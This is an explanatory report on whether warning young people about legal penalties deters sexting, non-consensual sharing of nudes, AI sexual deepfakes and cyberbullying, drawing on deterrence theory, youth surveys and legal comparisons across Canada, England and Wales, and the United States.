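# Does telling young people about legal penalties deter sexting, cyberbullying and image-based abuse?

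## What does it mean to deter young people by telling them the penalties?

Deterrence means preventing an act through fear of the punishment that may follow it. Schools, police forces and governments rely on it when they tell teenagers that passing round a classmate's nude picture is a crime, or that making a fake one with AI can bring a criminal record. A penalty message tells people that an act is illegal and what the punishment is, whether in a lesson, advert, notice or on-screen warning. Such messages are cheap, and they can change only what a young person believes or has in mind, not the phone, the app or the number of police officers. Whether that is enough to deter young people depends on the act and on whether a theory of punishment about 250 years old is correct.

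### Four acts, and how common they are

Sexting is sending a nude or sexual image of oneself to another person by phone or online, as when a 15-year-old sends one to her boyfriend. If he shows it to his friends after they break up, that is non-consensual sharing, which means passing on or showing someone's intimate image without their agreement. A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake sexual image or video of a real person, made with AI. A pupil can make one by uploading a classmate's holiday photo to a nudify tool, which is an app, website or bot that turns ordinary photos into fake nudes. Cyberbullying is repeatedly and deliberately harming someone through phones, computers or online services, as when members of a group chat insult the same boy every evening for a month. Image-based abuse is the wider term for making, sharing or threatening to share intimate images of someone without their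 consent, including fake ones.

The two most recent large US surveys of sexting differ on both how common it is and whether it is rising. Thorn, a child-safety charity, surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17 in November and December 2025 and found that 11 per cent of those aged 13 to 17 had ever shared a nude of themselves, down four percentage points from a year earlier (*Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025*, 2026). The criminologists Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin surveyed 3,466 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and found that 23.9 per cent had sent a sext, up from 14 per cent in 2019 (reported in Galoustian, *Study Finds Teen 'Sexting' Surge, Warns of Sextortion, Privacy Risks*, 2026). Hinduja and Patchin counted "sexually suggestive" images, which is a broader category than nudes, and Thorn recruited its respondents through their parents, which may have made some of them cautious. These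 differences could account for the gap in level, but they don't obviously explain why the rate fell in one survey and rose in the other.

Estimates of non-consensual sharing vary similarly. Only 3 per cent of the 9-to-17-year-olds in Thorn's survey said they had shared someone else's nude online without that person's knowledge, down from 10 per cent the year before. A drop that steep may reflect a problem with the sample. In Hinduja and Patchin's survey, 32.4 per cent of teenagers had received a sext, and a third of those admitted sharing one without consent, or roughly 11 per cent of all the teenagers surveyed.

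In Thorn's survey, 2 per cent of teenagers had made a sexual deepfake of somebody else, and 4 per cent knew that somebody had made one of them. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a nationally representative survey of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, found that 8 per cent had created AI sexual content, but that includes content showing fictional characters, celebrities and the teenagers themselves as well as classmates. The Jerusalem Post reported a much higher figure from a study in PLOS One, led by Chad Steel of George Mason University, in which 55.3 per cent of 557 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 had created at least one "nudified" image. The gap between 2 and 55 per cent is too large to be chance in samples of this size, so the questions or the recruitment must differ a great deal. Steel's team describes a move from traditional sexting to AI fabrication, which suggests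 that some of the teenagers made these images of themselves. For fakes of other people, the low single-digit figures seem the safer estimate, at least until someone repeats Steel's study.

Cyberbullying is far more common. The Cyberbullying Research Center's *Cyberbullying Rates Continue to Climb* (2025) presented a national survey of about 3,500 Americans aged 13 to 17. According to *Fast Facts*, a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, more than 58 per cent had been cyberbullied at some time, more than 30 per cent had been in the previous 30 days, and 16 per cent had cyberbullied someone else. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found a similar lifetime figure of 53 per cent among 3,454 children aged 10 to 17 (*How common is cyberbullying among children in Australia?*). Yet in another US study, described in Galoustian's *Cyberbullying in Any Form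 Can Be Traumatizing for Kids* (2025), nearly 90 per cent of teenagers had experienced some form of cyberbullying.

A finding about "cyberbullying" or "sexting" means little unless one knows which act the researchers measured, because definitions differ. Hinduja told WestEd (2024), an education research agency, that he and Patchin define cyberbullying as wilful and repeated harm. The US government's definition of bullying, given in a literature review by the federal juvenile justice office OJJDP, also requires an imbalance of power. The same review cites a classification that counts distributing a victim's nude pictures as cyberbullying and, confusingly, calls it "sexting".

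The relevant figures for deterrence are how many young people do these things. On the lower estimates, a class of 30 teenagers contains perhaps one who has passed on someone else's nude, probably none who has made a deepfake of another person, and four or five who have cyberbullied. So almost nobody in a lesson on deepfake law was going to offend anyway. Such low rates also make a deterrent effect hard to detect. A trial would need about 2,300 pupils in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 2 per cent to 1 per cent.

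### Certainty, severity and swiftness

The Italian Enlightenment philosopher Cesare Beccaria and the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham founded the theory of deterrence. It describes a punishment by its certainty (how likely it is), severity and swiftness. Beccaria thought certainty mattered most, writing that "the certainty of punishment even if moderate will always make a stronger impression" than the fear of a harsher one that people hope to escape.

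Research that began some two centuries later mostly supports Beccaria. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, the usual authority, concluded in *Deterrence* (2013) that a larger or better-placed police presence consistently deters crime, while lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research arm, told lawmakers in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) that even draconian punishment does not deter people who see only a slim chance of getting caught. That one-page bulletin was based on another of Nagin's 2013 essays. A later chapter by Nagin, also titled *Deterrence*, makes the narrower claim that the certainty of apprehension deters more than anything that happens afterwards.

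Two of the studies in that chapter concern young people. Courts generally punish offenders more heavily once they reach the age of majority, often 18, so if harsher penalties deterred crime, offending should drop abruptly at that age. David Lee and Justin McCrary examined individual crime histories from Florida and found a drop so small that it could easily be chance. Randi Hjalmarsson used a US survey of young people that began in 1997. Young men's estimates of the risk of jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points when they reached the age of majority, but she found no convincing evidence that their self-reported offending changed. This is about the closest the general literature comes to testing a penalty message, because perceived risk rose without a clear change in behaviour. However, the rise was small, and car theft is very different from what young people do in a group chat.

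A punishment has to be somewhat severe to deter people, but it need not be extreme. Nagin also accepts the findings of a study of California's "three strikes" law, in which people facing a very long sentence for their next serious conviction had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than comparable offenders who were not. In a randomised trial, people who owed court fines paid them when the alternative was a short but imminent spell in jail.

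Researchers have studied the swiftness of punishment less. A review by the research firm NSI (2024) ranks it behind likelihood and ahead of severity. Nagin is more doubtful, because swiftness is hard to measure and theory does not settle whether faster punishment deters more or less, since someone facing an unpleasant punishment may rationally prefer to get it over with.

One reason the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment is that getting caught has consequences beyond the legal penalty. Nagin points to informal sanctions, which come from parents, friends or school rather than the justice system. These can be worse than the legal penalty, and they follow whatever the sentence. Young people also describe being held back by fears that don't depend on the law. Among the 9-to-17-year-olds Thorn surveyed, 13 per cent had considered sending a nude but had not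 done so. Their main reason was fear that the picture would leak, and they also feared what peers would think or that their parents would find out.

### What has to go right

A penalty message can stop a 15-year-old from forwarding a picture only if there is a law against it. The teenager must also learn of the law, believe it applies to them, expect to be caught, care about the punishment, and remember all this when they are about to forward the picture.

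The idea comes from the legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley, who worked mainly on adults and ordinary crime. In *Does Criminal Law Deter?*, Robinson (2004) argued that the way lawmakers write criminal rules deters crime only in the unusual situations where these preconditions hold, and that even then the effects are minor and unpredictable. This strong conclusion concerns the wording of rules, not policing, so it does not contradict Nagin on the value of officers on the street.

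Deterrence can fail at the first step if people don't know the law. Darley, Robinson and Carlsmith, in *The Ex Ante Function of the Criminal Law*, questioned 203 residents of four US states whose law departed from the majority position, to see whether they knew their own state's law. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *More Time Doesn’t Mean Less Crime*, Robinson's research found that people's answers followed their views of what the law ought to be, and that the actual law had no effect on them. Even a pupil who knows that child sexual abuse images are illegal may think of the offence as something adult strangers commit, and not connect it with a photo of someone in Year 10. The next section covers how much teenagers know about the law.

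A message about penalties is least able to change whether young people expect to get caught, because telling them that offenders get caught does not make it true. In Penn Today's *Do stiffer rules deter criminals* (2004), Robinson said that people rarely think they will be caught. They think the acquaintance whom the police picked up was stupid and that they would not make the same mistake. Langreo's *Students Are Sharing Sexually Explicit ‘Deepfakes.’ Are Schools Prepared?* (2024) reported a survey of 1,316 US high-school students from summer 2024, in which only a third said their school did a good job of catching those who share non-consensual deepfakes. Even students who are identified may face little punishment. In October 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey used a nudify tool on photos of more than 30 girls, and Common Sense Media notes that the school suspended one boy,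 temporarily. Pupils there who later hear a talk about felony charges can weigh it against that outcome.

Even someone who knows the law may not think of it when they act, because of anger, fear or the people they are with. This may affect adolescents more, for reasons discussed later.

The losses at each condition compound. If, for illustration, the law exists and each of the five remaining conditions holds for 80% of teenagers, independently of the others, then all five would hold for only about a third of teenagers (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

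### The decision rule

Economists write the choice as a comparison, in a tradition that runs from Bentham to Gary Becker's economic theory of crime. A person refrains when

$$p \times C \times d > G$$

where *p* is perceived certainty, meaning how likely the person thinks it is that someone will catch and punish them, whatever the true rate; *C* is how bad the punishment seems; *d* is a weight between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the punishment recedes into the future; and *G* is the gain the person expects from the act. Robinson's remark to Penn Today about benefits being "immediate and definite" is a remark about *d*: the laugh comes now, the court date in eight months if at all.

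In an example with invented numbers, a 16-year-old is about to forward a classmate's nude to a group chat. He would gain 10 units from the attention and lose 400 if he is legally penalized, but he counts the penalty at half weight because it is months away.

| Case | Perceived chance | Cost of penalty | Weight for delay | Expected cost | Against a gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 400 | 0.5 | 2 | Forwards it |
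| Penalty doubled | 1% | 800 | 0.5 | 4 | Forwards it |
| Punishment immediate | 1% | 400 | 1 | 4 | Forwards it |
| Chance raised to 10% | 10% | 400 | 0.5 | 20 | Refrains |

Doubling a penalty he already knows about adds 2 units to the scale, which leaves him well short of 10. If only the penalty changed, it would have to grow more than fivefold to stop him. If he thinks the chance is one in a thousand, the penalty would have to grow more than fiftyfold, and if he thinks the chance is zero, no penalty is large enough.

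In the formula, doubling the chance of punishment from 1 to 2 per cent has the same effect as doubling the penalty. In practice, certainty matters more, partly because a chance near zero has room to rise tenfold, whereas a penalty that already sounds ruinous does not. Nagin also reads the evidence on prison terms as showing that each added year deters less than the one before. Being found out also brings informal sanctions. If the boy thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that his parents will find out tomorrow, and that this would mean a loss of 150 units, the expected loss is 15, which is enough to stop him without the criminal law.

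Under this rule, a lesson that describes the penalties accurately can weaken deterrence as well as strengthen it, because it matters only so far as it changes what pupils already believed. A pupil who vaguely imagines prison, and then learns that first offenders of that age usually get a warning, will expect a milder punishment than before.

### Fear and disapproval

A law can also change what people believe is wrong. Darley and colleagues observe that people obey the law either because they fear punishment or because they believe the law is morally right. A teenager who saw sexual deepfakes as a prank may learn from a law against them that the community considers them wrong, change their mind, and stop without thinking about punishment. This is a change in norms rather than deterrence, though the same classroom talk may produce both.

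How much telling young people the law could change their attitudes varies with the act. Common Sense Media found that 82 per cent of teenagers who had seen AI sexual content already agreed that making it of someone without permission should be illegal. But 23 per cent thought such content was less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt", and a clear statement of the law might change their minds. For real images, 35 per cent of the 9-to-17-year-olds Thorn surveyed in 2025 put all or most of the blame for a leaked nude on the person in it, down from 49 per cent in 2019. Sexting is harder to address because the young person being warned is often also the person the law is meant to protect, and people may not want to teach her that she has done wrong.

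Telling teenagers the penalties could deter them by making them afraid of punishment or by showing them that the law treats the act as wrong. If the message works through fear, it should have little effect on teenagers who are sure they won't get caught, and its effect should fade if they see offenders go unpunished. If it works by marking the act as wrong, it should influence even those who feel safe from punishment, provided they respect the person telling them. A study that only compares offending before and after a lesson cannot show which explanation is right. Researchers would also have to ask the pupils how likely they thought they were to get caught and whether they thought the act was wrong.

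## Do young people know what the law says?

Most teenagers know, or correctly guess, that passing on a classmate's nude or making a fake one is illegal. They know much less about exactly what the law covers, and many think it forbids more than it does. Research on adults suggests that teenagers may also not know what the punishment would be.

### Real images

The best recent figures on real images come from a Canadian survey of more than 1,000 teenagers aged 13 to 18, which the research project behind it described in October 2025 as "recently conducted" (DIY Digital Safety, 2025). That month, Charlotte Nau, Christopher Dietzel and Estefanía Reyes reported in an article for The Conversation, republished by Western News (2025), that at least 90 per cent of the teenagers knew that several forms of "technology-facilitated sexual violence" were illegal. The researchers' term covers non-consensual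 sharing, sexual name-calling and other sexual harassment online, but they don't list which forms passed 90 per cent. Seven per cent of the teenagers admitted committing at least one form. The figures don't show how many of that seven per cent knew the law, and it could be all or none of them.

The same teenagers did worse on questions about pictures of themselves. Sixty-one per cent thought it was illegal to send a nude of oneself to other young people, and 26 per cent thought it was illegal even to take one. The researchers count both beliefs as mistakes because minors in Canada may exchange sexual images if both agree and keep the images private.

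That seems a little harsh on the 61 per cent, because the exception is narrow and a teenager who answers "illegal" has the general rule right. GBV Learning Network's *Supporting Youth Experiencing Technology-Facilitated Sexual Violence*, a Canadian guide, first states that taking or sharing a sexual picture of anyone under 18 is a serious crime, then adds that two young people may do it by consent. A pupil who remembers only the rule will give the answer the researchers marked wrong. Even so, teenagers who made this mistake were less likely to seek help when someone abused them.

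An older US study distinguishes knowing that sexting is a crime from expecting to get into trouble for it. The Journalist's Resource's *Older teens less likely to think sexting would get them in trouble* reports that researchers at the University of New Hampshire and Boston University analysed telephone interviews with a nationally representative sample of 1,560 children aged 10 to 17. Only 14 per cent thought sexting was not a crime or were unsure. The study, which was due to appear in *Computers in Human Behavior*, counted "sexually suggestive" images as well as explicit ones, and did not limit sexting to pictures of oneself. It dates from 2018, but its sample size, ages and method match those of the Third Youth Internet Safety Survey. If that survey is the source, the interviews took place between August 2010 and January 2011, before Snapchat launched.

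Although most of the children knew sexting was a crime, they disagreed about how likely it was to have consequences. Three-quarters of girls and two-thirds of boys thought sexting was extremely likely to lead to trouble at school. Children aged 10 to 12 were the most likely to expect consequences, and older teenagers expected fewer. By 16, many may have seen classmates send pictures without anything happening, in which case their lower estimate was probably more accurate. In the decision rule, teenagers who know the law equally well can therefore differ in perceived certainty.

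Young people may also know that an act is a crime without knowing which crime it is. In a 2014 Drexel University survey of US undergraduates, most said they had not known as minors that sexting could count as child pornography.

### Sexual deepfakes

Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) reports the most specific survey on fakes, an American one from September and October 2024 that included 724 teenagers aged 13 to 17. Of these teenagers, 78 per cent said it was illegal for someone under 18 to make a deepfake nude of another minor, 20 per cent said it was legal and 2 per cent said it depends.

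The published answers include no "don't know", so some of the 78 per cent must have been guessing. If everyone who didn't know picked "legal" or "illegal" at random, the 20 per cent who said "legal" would be half of the guessers, and another 20 per cent would have guessed correctly. That would leave 58 per cent who knew the answer. The true figure could be higher, since some who said "legal" may have believed it rather than guessed.

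Thorn also asked about fake nudes of adults, and 74 per cent of the teenagers said a minor could not legally make those either, nearly the same share as for fakes of minors. At the time, federal law banned fake nudes of minors but did not criminalise those of adults, so the correct answer for adults depended on the state. In the same survey, 84 per cent of teenagers thought that deepfake nudes harm the person shown. Many may have inferred the law from that belief, much as the adults in Robinson and Darley's work inferred it from their moral views. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 has since brought federal law closer to the teenagers' answer by making it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, whether real or fake, though it does not cover making a fake and keeping it.

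The Canadian teenagers were less certain about fake sexual videos than about the other acts. British teenagers have been asked only a vaguer question. For UK Safer Internet Centre's *Smart tech, safe choices* (2026), the polling firm Opinium surveyed 2,018 children aged 8 to 17 in November 2025. Of those aged 13 to 17, 67 per cent agreed that pictures, images or writing created by AI can still break the law, 7 per cent disagreed and 17 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed. A teenager could agree while thinking of a fraudulent email. The result is therefore evidence that few teenagers think AI puts them beyond the law, but little evidence of whether they know the rule on sexual fakes.

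The figure was much lower when Desroches, Hull and colleagues (2025) asked a harder question in *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes*. They surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales in April 2025, and only 14 per cent were aware of the current legislation on deepfakes. Most of these people were adults, but age is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Someone can assume that making a fake nude must be illegal without having heard of any law against it. That assumption may be enough to deter them, although it gives them no idea of the penalty.

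Internet Matters (2024) surveyed UK families in June 2024 and found that 61 per cent of children did not know or understand the term "deepfake". Only 31 per cent of the teenagers Thorn surveyed had heard of "deepfake nudes". Both surveys are more than two years old, and the word has probably spread since. Still, a school that wants pupils to recognise the offence would do better to describe what a nudify tool does than to put "deepfakes are illegal" on a poster.

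### Cyberbullying

Young people are more divided about cyberbullying. Public Safety Canada's *Cyberbullying Public Awareness Research 2024* (2024) reported an online survey of Canadians aged 14 to 24 in September and October 2024:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Cyberbullying is illegal | 42% |
| It is mostly illegal, but it depends on what it consists of | 24% |
| It is legal | 11% |
| Don't know | 21% |

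The second answer is arguably the best. Canada has no single offence of cyberbullying, so prosecutors use other offences, such as criminal harassment, making threats and non-consensual sharing. Fifty-nine per cent of 14-to-17-year-olds flatly called cyberbullying illegal, compared with 32 per cent of 18-to-24-year-olds, so the younger group may have understood the law less well. If fear of the law restrains people, this misunderstanding could help deter the younger group until they learn what the law says.

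The share answering "illegal" fell from 48 per cent in 2019 to 44 per cent in 2022 and 42 per cent in 2024, even though the government ran an awareness campaign over those years. That campaign aimed largely to tell young people where to find help, so it is a poor test of whether publicity can teach the law. It does illustrate how hard they are to reach, since the share who said they had learned about cyberbullying from adverts or public service announcements fell from 59 per cent in 2019 to 34 per cent in 2024.

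### Why the rule is hard to teach

The law on sexual images differs between Toronto, Leeds and Ohio, so a teacher in each place would have to explain the same acts differently. For example, two 15-year-olds might send each other nudes. One might later forward the other's picture to friends, and a classmate who sees it might make a fake nude of a third pupil.

| | Canada | England and Wales | United States |
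|---|---|---|---|
| Two 15-year-olds privately exchange nudes | Lawful if both consent and keep the images private | Illegal, though police often take no formal action | Illegal under federal law; state laws vary |
| One forwards the other's nude | Child pornography law or a lighter intimate-image offence | Law on indecent images of children | Child pornography law, the Take It Down Act or a state offence |
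| A classmate makes a fake nude of a minor | Can count as child pornography | Illegal, as an indecent "pseudo-photograph" | Illegal under federal law |
| Youngest age for a criminal charge | 12 | 10 | Varies by state; many set no minimum |

Canada, England and Wales, and the United States differ most on consensual sexting. Canada's exception comes from a 2001 Supreme Court ruling, *R v Sharpe*, so a teenager who looked up the Criminal Code would not find it. England and Wales have no general exception for teenage couples, but since 2016 police have been able to record the offence and close the case because formal action would not be in the public interest. A teacher there who says "you could get a criminal record for this" is therefore correct about the law but misleading about what usually happens. Some US states have created lighter offences for teenagers who sext, while in others prosecutors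 may have only child pornography law to use.

It matters which offence a lesson describes. In Canada, distributing child pornography carries a maximum of 14 years in prison, while sharing an intimate image without consent, an offence that applies whatever the victim's age, carries a maximum of five. *Misunderstandings and Intentional Misrepresentations* (Dodge, 2024) challenges the habit of treating both consensual and non-consensual sharing as child pornography. Teachers who use that label can quote the more frightening 14-year maximum, but they also put a girl who sent her boyfriend a picture in the same legal category as the boy who passed it round. Pupils who think this absurd may stop believing the rest of the lesson.

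The law on fakes also keeps changing, which makes it harder to know. Nau and colleagues attribute the Canadian teenagers' uncertainty to differences between provinces, some of which let victims sue while others treat such a video as child pornography. But criminal law in Canada is federal, so provinces differ mainly in the right to sue and in how local courts and police apply the same code. On either account, a 14-year-old answering a national survey could hardly be expected to know which rules apply.

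News coverage may have misled teenagers in Britain about the law. The Christian Institute's *One in six UK adults report seeing deepfake porn* described a period when sharing non-consensual intimate images was already illegal under the Online Safety Act 2023, but the ban on creating them, which Parliament passed in June 2025, had not yet come into force. That ban protects adults; making an indecent fake photograph of a child has been a crime in England and Wales since the 1990s. A pupil who saw a headline about the government outlawing the creation of deepfakes could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that making one of a classmate had been legal until then.

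Whether a legal warning is accurate also depends on the pupil's age. An 11-year-old who forwards a classmate's nude is old enough to be prosecuted in Leeds but not in Toronto. A Toronto school that gives every year group the same talk is therefore warning its youngest pupils about a criminal charge they are too young to face.

A short rule such as "never share a nude of anyone under 18" avoids most of this and is safe advice in all three places. But it can lead teenagers to the mistaken belief, found in the Canadian survey, that the law is against them as well as against the person who abused them.

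### Beliefs about punishment

The main evidence on what people believe about punishment comes from studies of adults and ordinary crime. *Missing Link in General Deterrence Research* (Kleck, Sever and colleagues, 2005) tested whether people in places that punish crime more believe that punishment there is more certain, severe or swift. Interviewers telephoned 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties in the United States, and the researchers compared their answers about local punishment with official statistics for each county. Higher actual levels of punishment had no detectable effect on these beliefs.

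Criminals and non-criminals did not differ significantly in their perceptions of risk, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. One might have expected offenders to be better informed, since they have more reason to be.

This result is a problem for the many deterrence studies that compare crime rates between places or years with different levels of punishment, because they use the actual level as a proxy for what people believe. *Objective Risks and Individual Perceptions of Those Risks*, a later article on the same dispute, reports that such studies make up more than 80 per cent of the deterrence research in economics journals. If people's beliefs about punishment are barely related to its actual level, a fall in crime after sentences rise needs some other explanation.

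*Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* describes two camps that disagree about the mismatch between people's estimates and official figures. One sees it as a challenge to deterrence theory, while the other considers it misleading and uninformative. The article applies "coherent arbitrariness", an idea from behavioural economics, to this dispute. People asked to put a number on something unfamiliar may pick an almost arbitrary starting point, yet adjust it sensibly when circumstances change. A teenager might have no idea whether the chance of getting caught for making a fake nude is 2 per cent or 40 per cent, but still raise their estimate after police arrest somebody at a nearby school. If people behave like that, a survey would find little relation between their estimates and official figures even though deterrence was working.

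This would also help reconcile Kleck's finding with Nagin's evidence that police presence deters. Anyone can see a patrol car, but hardly anyone knows a county's average sentence for burglary. Tougher penalties for image-based abuse are similarly hard to notice, because they appear in statute books and court records that teenagers don't read.

Doubling the maximum penalty without telling anybody therefore does not change a teenager's calculation. The new law may still be worth having, since it lets courts punish offenders and gives victims a remedy. Any deterrence will come from what young people already assumed, and they usually assume that making a sexual deepfake is illegal. Publicity can fairly easily correct a belief about the maximum sentence, but beliefs about the chance of being caught have other sources. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) explains that people who have been punished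 use the experience to revise their estimate of the risk. Getting away with something presumably changes that estimate too, and a 16-year-old who has seen several nudes go round the year group without consequence has better information about the local risk than a visiting police officer's presentation can provide.

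## Are young people who know the law less likely to break it?

Surveys give little sign that knowing the law makes young people less likely to break it. Those who know that passing on someone else's nude is a crime have done it about as often as those who don't know. One small American study found that students who had known the law had sexted less. The published figures from another study don't support the common claim that students who knew the law had sexted more. In all of these studies, researchers questioned people only once, about what they had already done. Surveys like that can miss a real deterrent effect or show one that doesn't exist.

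### Sending a picture of oneself

The main evidence for deterrence comes from Strohmaier, Murphy and DeMatteo's *Youth Sexting* (2014). In an anonymous online survey, they asked 175 undergraduates at a large university in the north-eastern United States about sexting before they turned 18. Students who had known about the legal consequences at the time were significantly less likely to have sexted. The researchers described the deterrent effect as modest.

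The study counted explicit messages without a picture as sexting, so 54 per cent of the students had sexted as minors, but only 28 per cent had sent a photo. Nearly half of the sexters had therefore sent only words, which American child pornography law generally doesn't cover. If knowing about that law kept students from writing explicit messages, they had misunderstood it. Alternatively, cautious teenagers may simply pay more attention to the law and also sext less.

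The sample was also small. According to Drexel University's press release for the study, *Majority of Minors Engage in Sexting, Unaware of Harsh Legal Consequences*, 61 per cent of the students had not known that sexting could count as child pornography. If the study grouped students by that question, about 68 knew and 107 did not. With groups of that size, a gap in sexting rates must be at least about 15 percentage points to be statistically significant. A study this small would usually miss a gap of five or ten points, so any significant gap it does find is probably an overestimate.

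Students also had to remember what they had known years earlier. Someone who sent nudes at 16 has a motive to recall not knowing it was a crime, because ignorance is a better excuse than recklessness. Students who never sent any lack that motive, and this difference alone could produce the result. Memory of the act seems more reliable. Medical Xpress' *Teens still sending naked selfies* (2014) describes a survey in which Donald Strassberg, a psychologist at the University of Utah, asked 1,130 undergraduates about their time at high school. Nearly 20 per cent recalled sending a nude, almost exactly the rate he had found among pupils still at school.

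That earlier survey of pupils, published by Strassberg, McKinnon and colleagues in 2012, is said to contradict Strohmaier. According to Live Science's *Teen Sexting Still Rampant, Study Reveals*, they questioned 606 pupils at one private high school in the American Southwest and counted only explicit photos. Just under a fifth had sent one of themselves.

A law firm's press release, *Full Knowledge of Legal Consequences Doesn't Stop Teens From Sexting* (2012), presented the study as showing that teenagers who knew the possible legal consequences were more likely to sext. It gave rates of over 35 per cent for those who knew and 24 per cent for those who didn't. These can't be the rates for the whole school, because then at least 24 per cent of all students would have sent a picture, and the overall rate was below 20.

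The press release may have reversed a statistic. In the paper, as quoted in The Journalist's Resource's *“Sexting” by high school students*, Strassberg and his co-authors wrote that over a third of the pupils who had sent a picture did so despite believing there could be serious consequences. The share of senders who believed this can be very different from the share of pupils with that belief who sent a picture.

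The same article reports that 58 per cent of the pupils who answered a question about legal consequences thought they were serious. Taken at face value, this suggests deterrence, because it would mean that senders were less likely than other pupils to expect serious consequences. In a school of 606 where 18 per cent had sent a picture, about 11 per cent of those expecting serious consequences would have sent one, compared with about 28 per cent of the rest. This calculation isn't reliable either, because the 58 per cent leaves out pupils who skipped the question, while the "over a third" of senders may include them. The law firm also quoted Strassberg offering explanations for the surprising result, so he may well have seen that result in some subset of the pupils.

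A fair number of teenagers in the study sent nudes while expecting serious consequences, but the figures don't show whether knowing the law encourages or prevents sexting. Two years later, Strassberg still listed teenagers' understanding of the consequences among the questions that needed more research.

A more recent study, *Relations between peer influence, perceived costs versus benefits* (Najdowski, Cleary and Oja, 2023), found that adolescents who saw sex offender registration as a possible consequence were no less likely to have committed a sexual offence. Those who believed their friends approved of sexting were more likely to sext, and this belief mattered more than concern about the register. Registration would be about the heaviest penalty many teenagers could weigh, so its lack of visible influence fits the idea that they put the chance of it near zero.

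### Passing on someone else's picture

The evidence on non-consensual sharing comes from larger samples and is more consistent. The most detailed study, *Non-Consensual Sharing of Sexts* (Johnson, Mishna and colleagues, 2018), surveyed 800 Canadians aged 16 to 20 online in August and September 2017. It was a joint project of the University of Toronto and MediaSmarts, a Canadian media-literacy organisation. It defined a sext as a "sexy, nude or partially nude photo".

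They asked participants whether they had forwarded a picture electronically, shown it to someone in person or posted it publicly. They asked this separately about pictures the participants had requested, pictures that had arrived unrequested and pictures a third person had passed on. About 30 per cent of participants had done at least one of these nine things, including 35 per cent of males and 27 per cent of females.

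In a study by Johnson and colleagues, 65 per cent of participants knew that sharing intimate images without consent was against the law in Canada. Girls who knew this were slightly less likely to have electronically forwarded a picture they had asked for. The study found no other relationship between knowing the law and sharing, for either sex. With nine kinds of sharing and two sexes, there were 18 possible comparisons. At the usual threshold, about one comparison in 20 comes out significant by chance, so one slight result is roughly what one would expect if knowing the law made no difference.

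In the same survey, sharing was much more strongly related to other things, above all to moral disengagement, which means the reasons people give themselves for not counting a harmful act as wrong. Participants agreed or disagreed with 16 statements. Some of these statements blamed the victim, such as the claim that a girl "shouldn't be surprised" if her boyfriend shares her pictures after a break-up. Others played down the harm, spread the responsibility or compared sharing with something worse, such as cheating. Johnson and colleagues divided participants into high, middle and low scorers. Averaged over the nine kinds of sharing, 53 per cent of the high scorers who had received such a picture had shared it, compared with 17 per cent of middle scorers and 11 per cent of low scorers.

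Belief in traditional gender stereotypes followed a similar pattern (53, 18 and 9 per cent), and it was stronger among boys. Sharing was also linked to what young people thought their friends and peers did. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the link was 0.20 on average for their general impression of how many peers shared sexts, 0.33 for the number of close friends they knew had done it, and 0.42 for expecting friends to show them the pictures they received. The last figure suggests that some teenagers treat the pictures as something to trade.

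Some of the high scores on moral disengagement may be excuses made after the fact. A boy who has already forwarded his ex-girlfriend's picture has a reason to decide that it was her own fault. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that attitudes, rather than legal knowledge, cause sharing. But it does show that the survey could detect a strong relationship where one existed. If knowing the law were associated with a difference anywhere near as large as that between 53 and 11 per cent, Johnson and colleagues would have seen it.

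The survey could easily have missed a smaller difference. About 520 participants knew the law and 280 did not, so the true gap in sharing rates could be about seven percentage points wider or narrower than the survey showed. If knowing the law cut sharing from 33 to 28 per cent, that would spare many victims, but the survey would probably not have detected it.

Some of the sharing may also have happened before the law existed. Canada's law on intimate images took effect in 2015, and the 2017 survey asked whether people had ever shared a picture, so some of the 20-year-olds may have been reporting something they did at 16. Johnson and colleagues took their result to suggest that knowing about the crime does not deter sharing, and recommended that lessons present the law as a help to victims instead of a threat to offenders. The recommendation may be sound, but the survey can't rule out a modest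 deterrent effect.

Another Canadian survey found the same result. *Non-consensual Dissemination of Intimate Images*, a research abstract, reports on 816 people, 73 per cent of them women, who were asked about sharing or threatening to share another adult's nude or sexual image. One in six had done at least one of these. People who knew of the law did not differ significantly from people who didn't in sharing, threatening, the two combined, or willingness to do them.

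The participants were probably university students. A companion abstract, *Sharing is not Always Caring*, describes 816 young adults with an average age of 20.4. Dolan's *Psychologists identify myths that predict the willingness to share* (2022) reports a study of 816 undergraduates by Vasileia Karasavva, Jessie Swanek, Audrey Smodis and Adelle Forth, published in the *Journal of Sexual Aggression*. The matching number and subject suggest that all three describe the same people.

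About half of the 816 participants in Karasavva's study showed some willingness to share, but this group presumably includes people who were only a little less emphatic than the 51.8 per cent who said they "definitely would not". As in the MediaSmarts survey, participants who blamed the victim or minimised the harm tended to be more willing.

This sample may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. If two-thirds of the participants knew the law, as in the MediaSmarts survey, and knowing it cut offending from 20 to 15 per cent, the researchers would have had slightly less than a 50 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

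Deterrence takes more than knowing that a law exists, because a person who knows the law may still expect to get away with breaking it. Said and McNealey (2022), in *Nonconsensual Distribution of Intimate Images*, came closer to measuring the perceived certainty of punishment. In August and September 2021 they surveyed 713 students, with an average age of about 20, at a large university in the American Midwest. Eighteen per cent had shared someone's intimate image without permission, nearly all by showing it to somebody in person.

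Said and McNealey asked students how likely it was that someone reported for sharing an image would get into trouble with the authorities, and the average answer was 36 per cent. After the researchers allowed for other differences between students, those who had shared an image gave an estimate about one percentage point higher than those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Deterrence theory predicts that offenders would give a lower estimate.

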